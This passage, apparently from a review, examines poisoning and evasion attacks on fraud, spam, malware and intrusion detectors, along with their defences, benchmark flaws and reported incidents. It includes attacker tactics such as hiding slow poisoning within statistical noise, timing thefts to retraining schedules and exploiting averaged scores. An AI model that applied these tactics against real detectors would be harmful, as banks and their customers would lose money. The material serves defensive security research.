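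Hinder and colleagues proved that a detector comparing two adjacent sliding windows of equal length misses exactly those changes that repeat with the length of the window. For example, a detector that compares each 24 hours of traffic with the previous 24 hours cannot detect a pattern that repeats exactly every day. If the detector instead compares new data with everything collected so far, it can miss a change only if that change ends within the initial reference period. These results assume unlimited data, which removes chance variation.

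The simulations agreed with the theory in all but one case. One pattern went undetected with a reference window of 100 records but was easily detected with a window of 150. Running detectors with different windows therefore lets fewer patterns escape detection. The same mathematics can help an operator ignore harmless cycles. On data from a water network, windows of one day raised alarms at weekends, while windows of one week mainly detected a leak.

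With unlimited data, each of these detectors would detect slow poisoning, because a steady trend does not repeat. In practice, the attacker can hide the trend in chance variation. Suppose that a detector compares successive windows of 1,000 records and that half of the records normally have some feature. The difference in this share between two windows has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. An attacker who raises the share by 0.5 points per window is very unlikely to cause an alarm at any one comparison, but after 20 windows the share has risen by 10 points.

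Comparing the latest window with the first would reveal the change, because 10 points is about 4.5 standard errors. It would also reveal legitimate changes over the same period, so analysts would still have to find out why the data had changed.

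## Experiments on bank fraud detection

Banks label every payment themselves, relying partly on customers' complaints. An outsider can therefore create a false label only by getting a fraud through unnoticed or by disputing a genuine payment.

### What the attacker controls

Experiments that flip labels at random are weak evidence about what a fraudster outside the company can do. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, cites a test on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%. Someone with access to the insurer's database could flip those labels, but an outside fraudster would have to produce each wrong label separately.

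The attacker also controls few of the model's inputs, mainly the amount, time and number of transfers. The model mostly uses aggregates over the customer's history, such as the average transfer in the past month, and the same fraud changes these by different amounts for different victims. Suppose one customer has made 9 transfers in the past month and another has made 39, both averaging €200. If an attacker sends €400 from each account, the first customer's average rises to €220 and the second's to only €205.

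*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes further obstacles for fraudsters. Each experiment on the detector uses up a stolen or cloned card. Fraudsters normally can't observe some of the detector's inputs, such as the number of recent frauds at a shop's terminal. Even an authorised payment is poor evidence that a trick worked, because investigators may still block the card days later, and the model may have changed by then.

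Lunghi and colleagues consider evasion a more serious threat than poisoning. They argue that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to insert enough payments to affect a model trained on a payment company's full volume. But they add that retraining can give recent data extra weight, which may make poisoning easier. At a million payments a day, a thousand fraudulent payments that go undetected would make up about 0.0003% of a year's data but 0.0125% of the latest eight days' data.

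Few experiments have tested either view. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which presents an evasion attack, reports that only a handful of studies have examined attacks on card fraud models.

### Investigators' verdicts and late labels

Investigators' verdicts mainly cover payments that the model already flagged, unlike the labels that arrive later. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues proposed training one model on the verdicts and another on the delayed labels, then averaging their fraud probabilities. On two sets of real card payments, this gave more precise alerts than training a single model on all the labels, among which the delayed ones far outnumber the verdicts.

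In their larger study with Worldline, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also created abrupt drift by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the change, the share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% when they used only the model trained on delayed labels, and by 7.7% when they averaged it with the verdict model.

Neither study included an attacker. Separate training should limit the damage from frauds recorded as genuine payments, because they enter the verdict model's training data only if an investigator makes a mistake. Averaging the two models' scores creates a weakness, however, because only payments with an average very close to 1 trigger alerts. If poisoning lowers one model's score for a fraud from 0.98 to 0.40 while the other still gives 0.98, the average falls to 0.69, and investigators will probably never see the payment. Using the higher of the two scores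 would avoid this, but would probably flag more honest customers.

Another possible safeguard is to check some payments at random, so that the verdicts don't depend entirely on the old model. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this infeasible because investigators have to concentrate on the riskiest payments. With frauds at 0.2% of payments, 100 random checks a day would also find only one fraud every five days, whereas the model's 100 daily alerts found more than 20 fraudulent cards a day.

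A single correct alert can help clean more of the data in fraud detection than in intrusion detection. Investigators typically examine all the recent payments on a compromised card, so catching one fraud can also correct the labels of earlier ones. An intrusion analyst who finds one poisoned flow may have no comparable record linking it to the others.

### A simulated attack on an Italian bank

The most detailed experiment is in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), which uses online transfers from an Italian bank. Its two datasets cover December 2012 to September 2013 and October 2014 to February 2015, and together contain more than a million real legitimate transfers. Real frauds were scarce, so the researchers added synthetic ones until frauds made up 0.73% of the first dataset and 1.02% of the second. Only 627 of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the second dataset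 were real.

The experiments tested attacks on six detectors over two simulated months, with retraining every week or every two weeks. Recent transfers counted for more in training, to help the detectors follow changes in customers' spending. The attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers and could see their past transfers. The attacker used a substitute for the bank's detector to screen each fraudulent transfer before submitting it, and the thefts grew after each success. Accepted frauds entered the next training set as legitimate transfers. If the bank's detector flagged a transfer as fraud, the bank froze that customer's account and the attack on that customer ended.

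A white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector. A grey-box attacker knew which features it used and when the bank retrained it, but not the algorithm or the training data. A black-box attacker knew only some of the victims' past transfers. The grey-box and black-box attackers trained their substitute detectors on the bank's own 2012–13 data, which most outsiders would not have.

Attackers with grey-box or black-box knowledge were eventually caught on 53% to 91% of the victims' accounts. Average thefts still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or roughly €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule gave the grey-box attacker no consistent advantage. The white-box attacker was never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

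Losses depended heavily on the detector. Without a defence, black-box attacks stole an average of about €55,000 from a bank using a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and €291,000 from one using a linear support vector machine (SVM). But the random forest also wrongly flagged 7.27% of honest transfers, compared with 4.38% for the SVM, so part of its advantage may come from flagging more transfers overall.

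### Whether poisoning caused the losses

The attack inserted few poisoned records. The poisoning rates that Paladini and colleagues report imply that the detectors accepted about 55 to 114 frauds per grey-box or black-box attack, in a dataset of 475,767 transfers. This is at most 0.024% of the data, a far smaller share than in most of the experiments on filters, although backdoors in network detectors have needed even less.

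The thefts may also have grown because an accepted fraud immediately changes the victim's history. The detectors compute each customer's aggregates from past transfers that the bank believes are legitimate. The first transfer to the attacker's account looks suspicious partly because the account is new to that customer. The second goes to an account the customer has apparently paid before, so it would look less suspicious even to a model that never changed.

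Paladini and colleagues compared two retraining schedules but had no run without retraining, so their results don't separate the effect of training on poisoned records from the effect of the false transaction history. The difference matters for defence because removing poisoned records before training would protect the model but leave the false history in place. The bank could instead treat a recipient's account as new until the period for complaints has passed, but customers who had just started paying a new landlord would then face extra checks for longer.

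The simulation also leaves out customer complaints, so a customer is protected only if the detector flags a fraud. This probably exaggerates the losses, most of which come late in a successful attack. If the thefts from one customer grow by half each week, the first four weeks account for only about a sixth of the eight-week total. A customer who complained after four weeks would therefore prevent most of the loss and give the bank correct labels for the earlier frauds.

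### Weekly or fortnightly retraining

Overall, Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between weekly and fortnightly retraining. The main exception was a neural network facing a white-box attacker, who stole between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining and between €461,355 and €555,422 with fortnightly retraining.

Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis at the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, found a much larger difference. Ventura tested eight detectors against an attacker who could also imitate features such as the victim's internet address. In the white-box setting, the attacker stole 3.8 to 5.7 times as much from Italian victims with weekly retraining as with fortnightly. Against one detector, the total rose from about €2.1 million with fortnightly retraining to €10.6 million with weekly.

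Those amounts are hard to take literally. Ventura simulated only 15 victims, so €10.6 million is more than €700,000 each, a loss almost any customer would notice. The ratio is more informative, but it may reflect how often the attacker struck more than how often the detector was retrained. The white-box attacker struck after each retraining, so weekly retraining allowed about eight rounds of theft in two months instead of four. If the amount stolen grows by a third each round, eight rounds yield 4.2 times as much as four.

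The black-box results, where the attacker assumed weekly retraining regardless of the bank's actual schedule, support this explanation. In the main version of the attack, thefts from Italian victims differed by less than 20% between the two schedules for every detector, and for most were slightly higher with fortnightly retraining. Slower retraining may therefore help mainly against attackers who know the schedule and wait for it. A bank could get some of the same benefit by keeping the schedule secret or varying it, without letting the model fall behind its customers' behaviour.

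### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence, which adapts the idea of adversarial training to bank transfers. At each retraining, the bank follows these steps:

1. Train a preliminary model on the usual data, plus any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. Pick recent legitimate transfers at random. Keep the customer, amount and time, but change details such as the receiving account and the internet connection.
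3. Recalculate the aggregates and keep only the altered transfers that the preliminary model accepts as legitimate.
4. Put these into the training set in place of the originals, label them as frauds, and train the final model.

In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount at the same time to a Spanish account, made through a different connection. The amount and time are what the customer would choose, so the model has to learn from the other details.

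The table gives the average amount stolen across three attack strategies, with models retrained every two weeks. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The active-learning system combines the random forest with an autoencoder.

| Detector | Black-box: no defence | Black-box: with defence | White-box: no defence | White-box: with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
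| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| SVM | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |

The defence worked best with XGBoost, where it completely stopped every grey-box attack and one of the three black-box strategies. Excluding active learning, it reduced losses from the grey-box and black-box attacks it didn't completely stop by 44.75% to 99.52%. The introduction to *Fraud Detection Under Siege* gives the smallest reduction as 31.89%, but the detailed results show that figure as an increase, which occurred when a cautious black-box attacker faced the active-learning system. With weekly retraining, losses with that system sometimes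 rose by as much as 38.70%.

Active learning's weak result is odd, because the same random forest did very well on its own. One possible reason is that the autoencoder learns what normal transfers look like without labels, so marking an artificial transfer as fraud may have little effect on it.

Even the white-box attacker, who knew about the defence, stole 18.12% to 84.26% less. The detectors still caught almost none of this attacker's frauds, but fewer candidate frauds passed the attacker's own screening, so fewer were worth submitting.

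### Stopping the first fraud

Most of the benefit came from catching the attacker early. Against a black-box attacker, the random forest's median time to detection was 10 to 16 days without the defence and about three days with it. An attacker blocked at the first attempt cannot poison the model or the customer's history.

The defence was much less effective once a fraud had succeeded. In some tests, thefts grew faster from week to week with the defence than without it, although the total was smaller. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is better at stopping initial evasion than later poisoning, and suggest that poisoning may need a different method. Their results are therefore good evidence for blocking poisoned data before a detector learns from it, but only weak evidence that the defence can help a detector recover afterwards.

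The defence also depends on the attacker using a different connection from the victim's. Malware on the customer's own device can redirect a real transfer, so the connection looks normal. The bank's training data included synthetic frauds of this kind, but the defence did not generate any. Paladini and colleagues also did not test the defence against an attacker like Ventura's, who can imitate the victim in the features that the artificial frauds train the model to treat as signs of fraud.

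The way the researchers tuned the defence may also have inflated its results. They chose the share of artificial frauds partly by testing on frauds from their earlier white-box attacks, then evaluated the defence against the same kind of attack. The shares they chose ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the SVM, so a bank that expected one attack but faced another might choose the wrong share. The starting data also had to be free of poison, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than after years of unreported fraud.

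### Other defences on the same data

The outlier filter proposed by Paudice and colleagues brought no consistent benefit. Paladini and colleagues tried two versions of it, and average losses fell by as much as about 32% or rose by as much as about 46%, depending on the detector and the attacker's knowledge. They had expected the filter to fail because the frauds imitate each victim's normal behaviour and are not outliers.

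They attribute the swings mainly to which customers the attacker happened to choose. If so, averages over three runs are very noisy, and a modest improvement in any of these experiments may be due to chance. This doubt applies to much of the active-learning result, but hardly to XGBoost, whose losses almost disappeared whichever strategy the grey-box or black-box attacker used.

Standard adversarial training, which they could apply only to the neural network, was no better. It reduced average losses by 3.85% in the grey-box setting and 5.79% in the white-box setting, but increased them by 13.18% in the black-box setting. This training makes small changes directly to the model's inputs, whereas a real transfer changes many aggregates together. The artificial frauds probably worked better because they started as complete transfers, from which the bank calculated the aggregates as usual.

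Paladini and colleagues did not test TRIM, a defence that discards records which fit the model badly. They argue that a slow attack would have to insert many frauds before it measurably reduced the model's performance, and that the money would already have been stolen by then. The same objection applies to any defence that acts only after performance has visibly dropped.

The best defence also depends on the attack. In simulations of two poisoning attacks on an Italian bank's transactions, the most effective of six defences against the first attack reduced thefts by 28% on average. A different defence worked best against the second, reducing thefts by 56% on average. It cut losses by at least 96% when the attacker had partial or no knowledge, but by only 13% when the attacker had full knowledge. A bank that chose its defence based on a black-box test could therefore get far less protection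 than it expected against an insider.

### Losses prevented and customers wrongly blocked

The amount of money stolen is a useful measure because a detection rate doesn't show how much an attacker takes before being caught. For example, undefended XGBoost detected each of two black-box strategies on 71.11% of accounts, but attackers stole €264,530 with one and €148,696 with the other. But the amount stolen also depends on how rich the victims are, and it doesn't account for customers whom the bank wrongly suspects.

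The detectors already raised many false alarms before Paladini and colleagues added their defence. The researchers had tuned them to treat one missed fraud as roughly as bad as 100 false alarms. Undefended XGBoost caught 93.62% of ordinary frauds but also flagged 5.03% of honest transfers. Over the two-month test period, that was about 8,400 false alarms for some 2,100 frauds caught.

The defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. Most detectors still caught about as many ordinary frauds as before, so the harm was mainly to honest customers. For XGBoost, which raised 8,400 false alarms, an increase in that range would add about 1,100 to 7,000 in two months. The customers most affected are probably those who pay someone new from a new phone or while travelling, because their transfers resemble the artificial frauds.

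Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks happen. Suppose each extra false alarm costs the bank €10 in staff time and lost goodwill, and the defence prevents a theft of €264,530. With 1,100 extra alarms every two months, the defence pays for itself if there is one such attack every four years. With 7,000, it pays for itself only if there is one about every eight months. If each false alarm costs €50 instead, 7,000 of them cost more than the theft, so the defence would lose money even if there were an attack every two months.

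An attack on 30 customers steals about the same amount from a large bank as from a small one, but a bank with ten times as many transfers would have ten times as many extra false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues warn that overestimating the threat keeps causing extra false alarms and missed ordinary frauds, and that nobody yet knows how many stolen cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic danger.

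The effect of extra false alarms also depends on how many alerts investigators can check. Investigators who can check only 100 cards a day would not see most of the extra false alarms if these ranked low on the list. But if they ranked near the top, they would displace real frauds, some of which would then enter the next training set labelled as genuine payments. The false positive rate is calculated over all genuine payments, so it could be the same in both cases. A test for such a bank would need to measure how many of the top 100 alerts are frauds, with and without the defence, and repeat the measurement after each retraining.

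## Audits of the benchmark datasets and test methods

Few researchers test a defence under conditions close to an operator's daily work. Most report accuracy or F1 on a public dataset. Audits have found faults in the datasets and in how researchers split and score them, so these scores are a weak guide to how a defence will perform in a live system.

### Errors in CICIDS2017

CICIDS2017, which supplied the flows for the replay-buffer experiments, is one of the standard datasets for intrusion detection. Its creators ran simulated users and 14 kinds of attack on a test network and recorded about 2.8 million flows. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the raw packets and the program that converted them into flows.

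The program mistakenly ended each TCP flow at the first closing packet, whereas a TCP connection normally ends when both sides have sent one. It recorded the leftover packets as a second flow with the same label. These fragments contain no information about what the connection was for, and they make up 25.9% of the dataset.

The labels were unreliable too. The dataset's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between attacker and victim during a set period, whether or not an attack took place. After the auditors repaired the fragments, 1,365 flows were labelled "web brute force", but the attacker had sent no data in 1,214 of them. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original traffic, then trained a random forest on each version of the dataset.

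| Traffic | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| All traffic, weighted by class size | 2.8 million | 2.3 million | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cross-site scripting result is weak evidence, because the test set held only a quarter of the 27 flows, or about seven. The unchanged overall score is more informative. Botnet flows were 0.07% of the original dataset, so a backdoor that hid every one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

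Correcting the errors raised the classifier's scores here, so the errors had not simply inflated them. They could distort a test of a poisoning defence in either direction. A defence that relabelled the 1,214 empty flows as harmless would be right, but a score based on the original labels would count each one as a mistake. On the other hand, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* identifies attacks that the creators had failed to label. These act as accidental poison, and the supposedly clean model has already learned from them, so further poison may do less visible damage and a weak defence may look adequate.

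In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found many more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and released a recreated version. Two papers that report results on "CICIDS2017" may therefore have used different data. Switching to a newer dataset may not help, because Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) report in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that many newer datasets remain largely unanalysed.

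### Attacks that are too easy to recognise

These datasets would be unrealistic even if their labels were correct. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 65 attack types in seven datasets. Many types consisted of nearly identical flows, often because the datasets' creators had run one tool with one configuration against one target.

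A single feature was often enough to pick out an attack. In the CTU-13 dataset, which includes recordings of Neris, the botnet in Severi and colleagues' experiments, the best single feature gave F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.96 on the Neris traffic. In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, two features separated attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. They were the protocol and a packet counter that happened to reveal the sender's operating system.

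Uniform traffic would inflate the measured performance of any filter that relies on distances between records. If the clean flows in a class are almost identical, most poisoned flows stand out, and the researcher can set a tight cut-off without losing clean records. Relabelling by a vote among neighbours also works better, because the neighbours of a flow with a flipped label are near-copies with the correct label. On a network where attacks vary, the same cut-off would discard far more clean data.

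The same weakness can also make attacks look more effective than they are. Flood and colleagues altered only the protocol, timing and packet-counter features of attack flows in UNSW-NB15, and every model they tested classified the altered flows as harmless. A backdoor with a trigger in those features could therefore appear to work even if the poisoned training data had no effect on the model. This may have happened with Yang and colleagues' largest Windows trigger.

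The original tests of the drift detector CADE used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with the timestamps left in, although each attack in that dataset took place in a short period. When Flood and colleagues removed the timestamps, CADE's F1 score for recognising SSH brute-force attacks as new fell from 0.87 to 0.12, and its score for infiltration fell from nearly 1 to 0.05. On a corrected version of the dataset without timestamps, CADE scored above 0.99 for infiltration and for a denial-of-service attack, but zero for SSH. Repairing the data can therefore change a score more than most new methods do, though these results don't show that CADE is useless.

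Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers that had used these datasets. Only a few gave any sign that the researchers had looked at the raw traffic. None mentioned that some of the recorded "attacks" had failed, for example because the target port was closed.

### Training on the future

If researchers split a dataset at random, the model can train on events that happened after those in the test set. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) calls this temporal bias. It uses "spatial bias" for datasets whose proportions of malicious and harmless records differ from those in live use. The paper argues that both biases inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware classifiers, some of which reached 0.99.

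In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained on the first year, tested on the next four, and kept malware at about 10%, near the middle of estimates ranging from 6% to 16%. They found that the two biases could account for a fall of up to 50% in the performance of well-known classifiers.

A random split also hides the main drawback of sanitisation, which is the loss of honest records. In the earlier example, a software update moved the mean of honest traffic from 100 to 125, and a filter based on the old traffic discarded 31% of honest records. Suppose a researcher draws the trusted set at random from the whole period, half from before the update and half from after. The trusted records then have a mean of 112.5 and a standard deviation of 16, so the filter keeps everything from about 64 to 161 and discards under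 0.1% of honest records. The test would show almost no false positives for a filter that would fail badly on the day of the update. The filter would also let through poison at 160, so the random split makes the false positive rate look better but not the detection rate.

Even a careful time-ordered test can leave out difficult cases. Kan and colleagues excluded apps that only one to three antivirus engines had flagged, about 9% of the collection they drew from. This makes the comparison between classifiers cleaner, but it removes the apps that analysts and automatic labelling are most likely to mislabel, and an attacker could choose to submit such apps.

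### Choices that inflate a score

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. They warn against removing records with uncertain labels from the test data, and against cleaning data with information that would not be available in practice, such as removing outliers using statistics from the training and test data together. An outlier filter tested this way has limits set partly from legitimate traffic that a live system would not yet have seen.

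Tuning can have a similar effect. A researcher who can see which records are poisoned can pick the cut-off that best separates them from the clean ones, but an operator has to set it without that information. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing such settings on separate validation data. For a poisoning defence, that data should probably contain a different attack from the one in the final test, since the operator won't know which attack to expect.

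Spurious correlations appeared in 20% of the papers reviewed, meaning that a model could succeed by recognising an artefact unrelated to the security problem. Planted poison may also create artefacts. If a script gives every poisoned flow the same duration, a filter can detect those flows by their duration but may miss poison generated in other ways.

Comparisons with simple methods would expose some of these problems. If a model trained only on the trusted set does as well as one trained on the filtered data, the filter has added nothing. It would also be useful to compare the filter with discarding the same number of records at random.

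### When poison is rare

Arp and colleagues also show that a common measure, the plot of detection rate against false positive rate, can mislead when one class is rare. They used an artificial dataset with a class ratio of 1 to 100, though poisoned samples can be much rarer than that. The curve looked excellent, but most of the classifier's alarms were false.

Suppose 1,000,000 records arrive each day and 100 of them are poisoned. A filter catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 9,999 false flags, so only about 1% of the 10,099 flagged records are poisoned. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and honest records, 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. The table shows results for lower false positive rates, assuming an analyst needs five minutes per flagged record.

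| False positive rate | Records flagged per day | Share that is poison | Analyst hours per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,099 | 1% | 842 |
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 9% | 92 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 110 | 91% | 9 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, checking every flag would take about 105 people working eight-hour days. The operator could instead discard the flagged records unchecked. Filters don't discard at random, however, so this could damage the next model, even though losing a random 1% of the honest data would do little harm. If the million records were card payments, about 2,000 of them would be frauds, and the 9,999 false flags could include all of them. The next model would then have no frauds to learn from, even though the false positive rate would still be 1%.

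Small tests cannot establish the low false positive rates that an operator needs. If a filter wrongly flags none of 10,000 honest records, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence level, which means 300 false flags a day in this example. Supporting a claim of 0.01% requires about 30,000 honest records with no false flags. If many of those records are near-copies, as in the datasets that Flood and colleagues examined, 30,000 is too few.

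### Streams with controlled drift

Newer test frameworks replace the fixed dataset with a stream. Costa, De Paola and colleagues (2026), in *REFINE*, built streams from existing intrusion datasets in four steps:

1. Divide the harmless and malicious flows into groups of similar records.
2. Use some groups as the main behaviour and keep others back as the drifted behaviour.
3. Send the main behaviour first, then switch to the drifted one at a chosen point, with a fixed ratio of harmless to malicious flows.
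4. Test the detector on each window of the stream before using that window to update it.

A random forest trained once on flows from CICIDS2017 had an F1 score of 100% before the drift and 40% during it. A version that updated itself when it detected drift scored 99% during the drift. On a second dataset, the fixed model's F1 score fell to zero while its accuracy stayed at 90%, evidently because about 90% of the flows were harmless. Differences like this support evaluating on more than one dataset, as Apruzzese and colleagues advise in their assessment of machine learning for intrusion detection, which Flood and colleagues cite.

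Neither REFINE nor its forerunner includes poisoning, although the paper on the forerunner, *A Concept Drift Stream Generator for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Costa, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), lists adversarial attacks as one cause of drift. The main experiments also used abrupt drift at the highest intensity the data allowed, whereas slow poisoning imitates gradual change.

Labels arrive immediately in REFINE, and the adaptive model's score depends heavily on this. The drift in the CICIDS2017 stream lasted ten windows. If labels arrived ten windows late, the model would have no labelled examples of the new behaviour until the drift was over, so it would probably do about as badly as the fixed model. It would then start learning the drifted behaviour just as the old behaviour returned.

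The stream may also contain errors from its source data. Costa and colleagues describe removing missing and infinite values, but not repairing the broken flows. Their grouping step could therefore separate fragments from complete connections, making the difference look like drift.

Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025), in *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, added poison to a drifting stream. Every 5 to 20 batches, they picked 10% of the flows in a batch, added slight noise to some features and gave the flows wrong labels. Their defence uses clustering to find suspicious records, then applies RONI only to those records to test whether each one harms the model. It removed up to 90% of the poison. In a stream with both drift and poison, accuracy after the drift was 90% with the defence and 75% without it.

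This is a useful step, but the attack was weak. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues chose the poisoned flows at random, did not optimise the noise, and left stronger attacks to future work. They acknowledge that their system does not distinguish malicious drift from harmless drift. Their scores for ordinary detection may also be inflated. On the unbalanced data, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an accuracy of 0.998 but an F1 score, averaged equally across classes, of 0.816. After they added artificial records to the rare classes, both figures were 0.993, which suggests that they balanced the test data as well as the training data.

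### What a deployment-like test would need

A convincing test would keep records in time order and retrain the model many times under a stated update policy. It would release each label only when an operator would have received it, including the default "genuine" or "harmless" label for records that nobody questioned. It would also let the trusted set become outdated and treat the work of refreshing it as a drawback of the defence.

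The attacker in a test would have to know about the defence and respond to it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that few studies had used such attackers, so the limits of existing defences were poorly understood. A test for a live system should also let the attacker change tactics after each retraining, but limit how many records they can send and how much of the detector's output they can see.

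Results should include analyst hours. One way is to give every defence the same budget. Twenty hours a day at five minutes a record allows 240 checks, so the test would count how many poisoned records were among the 240 that each defence ranked highest. Earlier experiments already meet some of these requirements:

| Test | Time order | Retraining | Label delay | Attacker | Human cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
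| Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (card fraud) | Real | Mostly daily | 7 or 15 days | None | 100 cards a day |
| Chen and colleagues (Android malware) | Real | Monthly | None | None | Fixed number of labels a month |
| Paladini and colleagues (bank transfers) | Real | Weekly or fortnightly | No complaints ever arrive | Raises thefts after each success | False alarms counted |
| Costa and colleagues (network traffic) | Simulated | Every window or on an alarm | None | None | Not measured |
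| Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues (network traffic) | Simulated | On a drift alarm | None | Random poison | Not measured |

The card and bank studies both use dated payments and regular retraining, so a bank willing to share its data could probably combine delayed labels with an active attacker in one test.

A good argument for keeping controlled benchmarks is that nobody knows which records in field data are poisoned, so nobody can count the ones a defence missed. If a filter runs at a bank for a year and finds no poison, there may have been no attack, or the filter may have failed. Many things also change at once in a live system, so a drop in performance is hard to explain. Flood and colleagues add that real traffic raises privacy problems and is hard to label. They regard synthetic data as vital for research despite the faults they found.

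Synthetic data can also be much more varied than the current datasets. Flood and colleagues generated one denial-of-service attack under 60 combinations of web page size and network speed. In the most uniform group of flows, the share of near-identical pairs fell from 98% to 62%.

Researchers could keep this control and still approach live conditions by planting known poison in a recorded stream and adding one complication at a time. If a defence catches 90% of the poison when labels arrive immediately but 40% when they arrive 15 days late, and nothing else has changed, the delay caused the drop. A field trial could not isolate that cause, and a benchmark with a single training run would not reveal the drop.

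## Recorded attacks and what operators say they do

Companies that run live detectors have reported a few attempts by outsiders to poison systems that keep learning, mainly spam filters and antivirus products. They seldom report how much damage an attack did or which defence stopped it.

### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can report a message as spam or not spam, which gives spammers a way to influence the filter's training data. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts at this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

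Spammers have unusual control over the data because they write the emails and can also label them through accounts they control, whereas a card fraudster normally supplies only the payments.

Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the four attempts changed the filter's decisions, how many accounts took part or how Google noticed them. Google has a commercial interest in presenting Gmail as well protected, and outsiders can't check how well the filter performed. The account is therefore good evidence that such attacks happen, but it gives little evidence of how well Google's defences worked.

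Attackers can also use feedback to get innocent content blocked. Bursztein advises operators to check that user reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence, and never to let reports trigger a penalty directly. The same reasoning applies to a bank that receives false disputes.

### Harmless files that antivirus products blocked

The best-documented harm occurred at Microsoft. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that on 7 March 2013 the company's antivirus system wrongly identified three harmless programs as malware, including a Brother printer installer. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but they affected hundreds of thousands of customers. It then found that someone had submitted hundreds of harmless files the day before the errors, after altering the files so that Microsoft's automated analysis would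 mistake them for malware.

The system generated signatures, which are rules for recognising particular malware, and neither author mentions a retrained statistical model, so the attack is not a clear case of data poisoning in the strict sense. But it worked in the same way. Outsiders supplied data, an automated process labelled it, and the resulting rules went out to customers.

In a later talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) counted about 300 altered harmless files between 6 March and 12 April. Another campaign, which began on 29 April, used about 2,000 junk files and nearly caused a further false detection.

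Reuters reported in 2015 that AVG had also received waves of bad samples, about four times a year for four years, the last in early 2013. Avast had found altered copies of network drivers. Two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a rival, accused it of running such campaigns. Kaspersky denied this and said it had itself been a victim in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft.

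Kaspersky Lab openly ran a small experiment to show that competitors copied its work. It reported ten harmless files as malicious to VirusTotal, a Google service that collects antivirus verdicts on files and shares them with security companies. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were flagging all ten. A file with 15 "malicious" verdicts may therefore have only one real source for its label, which matters for any malware classifier whose training labels come from counting verdicts.

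### The VirusTotal case

The standard example of poisoning in security products is recorded in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many samples submitted to VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to produce variants of one ransomware file. Several antivirus vendors classified these as that family, although most of the variants wouldn't run.

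MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. But the entry doesn't name a model, compare any model's accuracy before and after, or list any references. The evidence shows that strange samples entered a shared collection and that vendors labelled them as ransomware, but not that any model became worse.

It is unclear from the samples whether they would harm a model. Labelling a broken copy of ransomware as "ransomware" is defensible, because it is still closer to ransomware than to ordinary software. Thousands of broken copies could distort what a model learns about the family, but they might also have no effect. The submitter and the motive are unknown.

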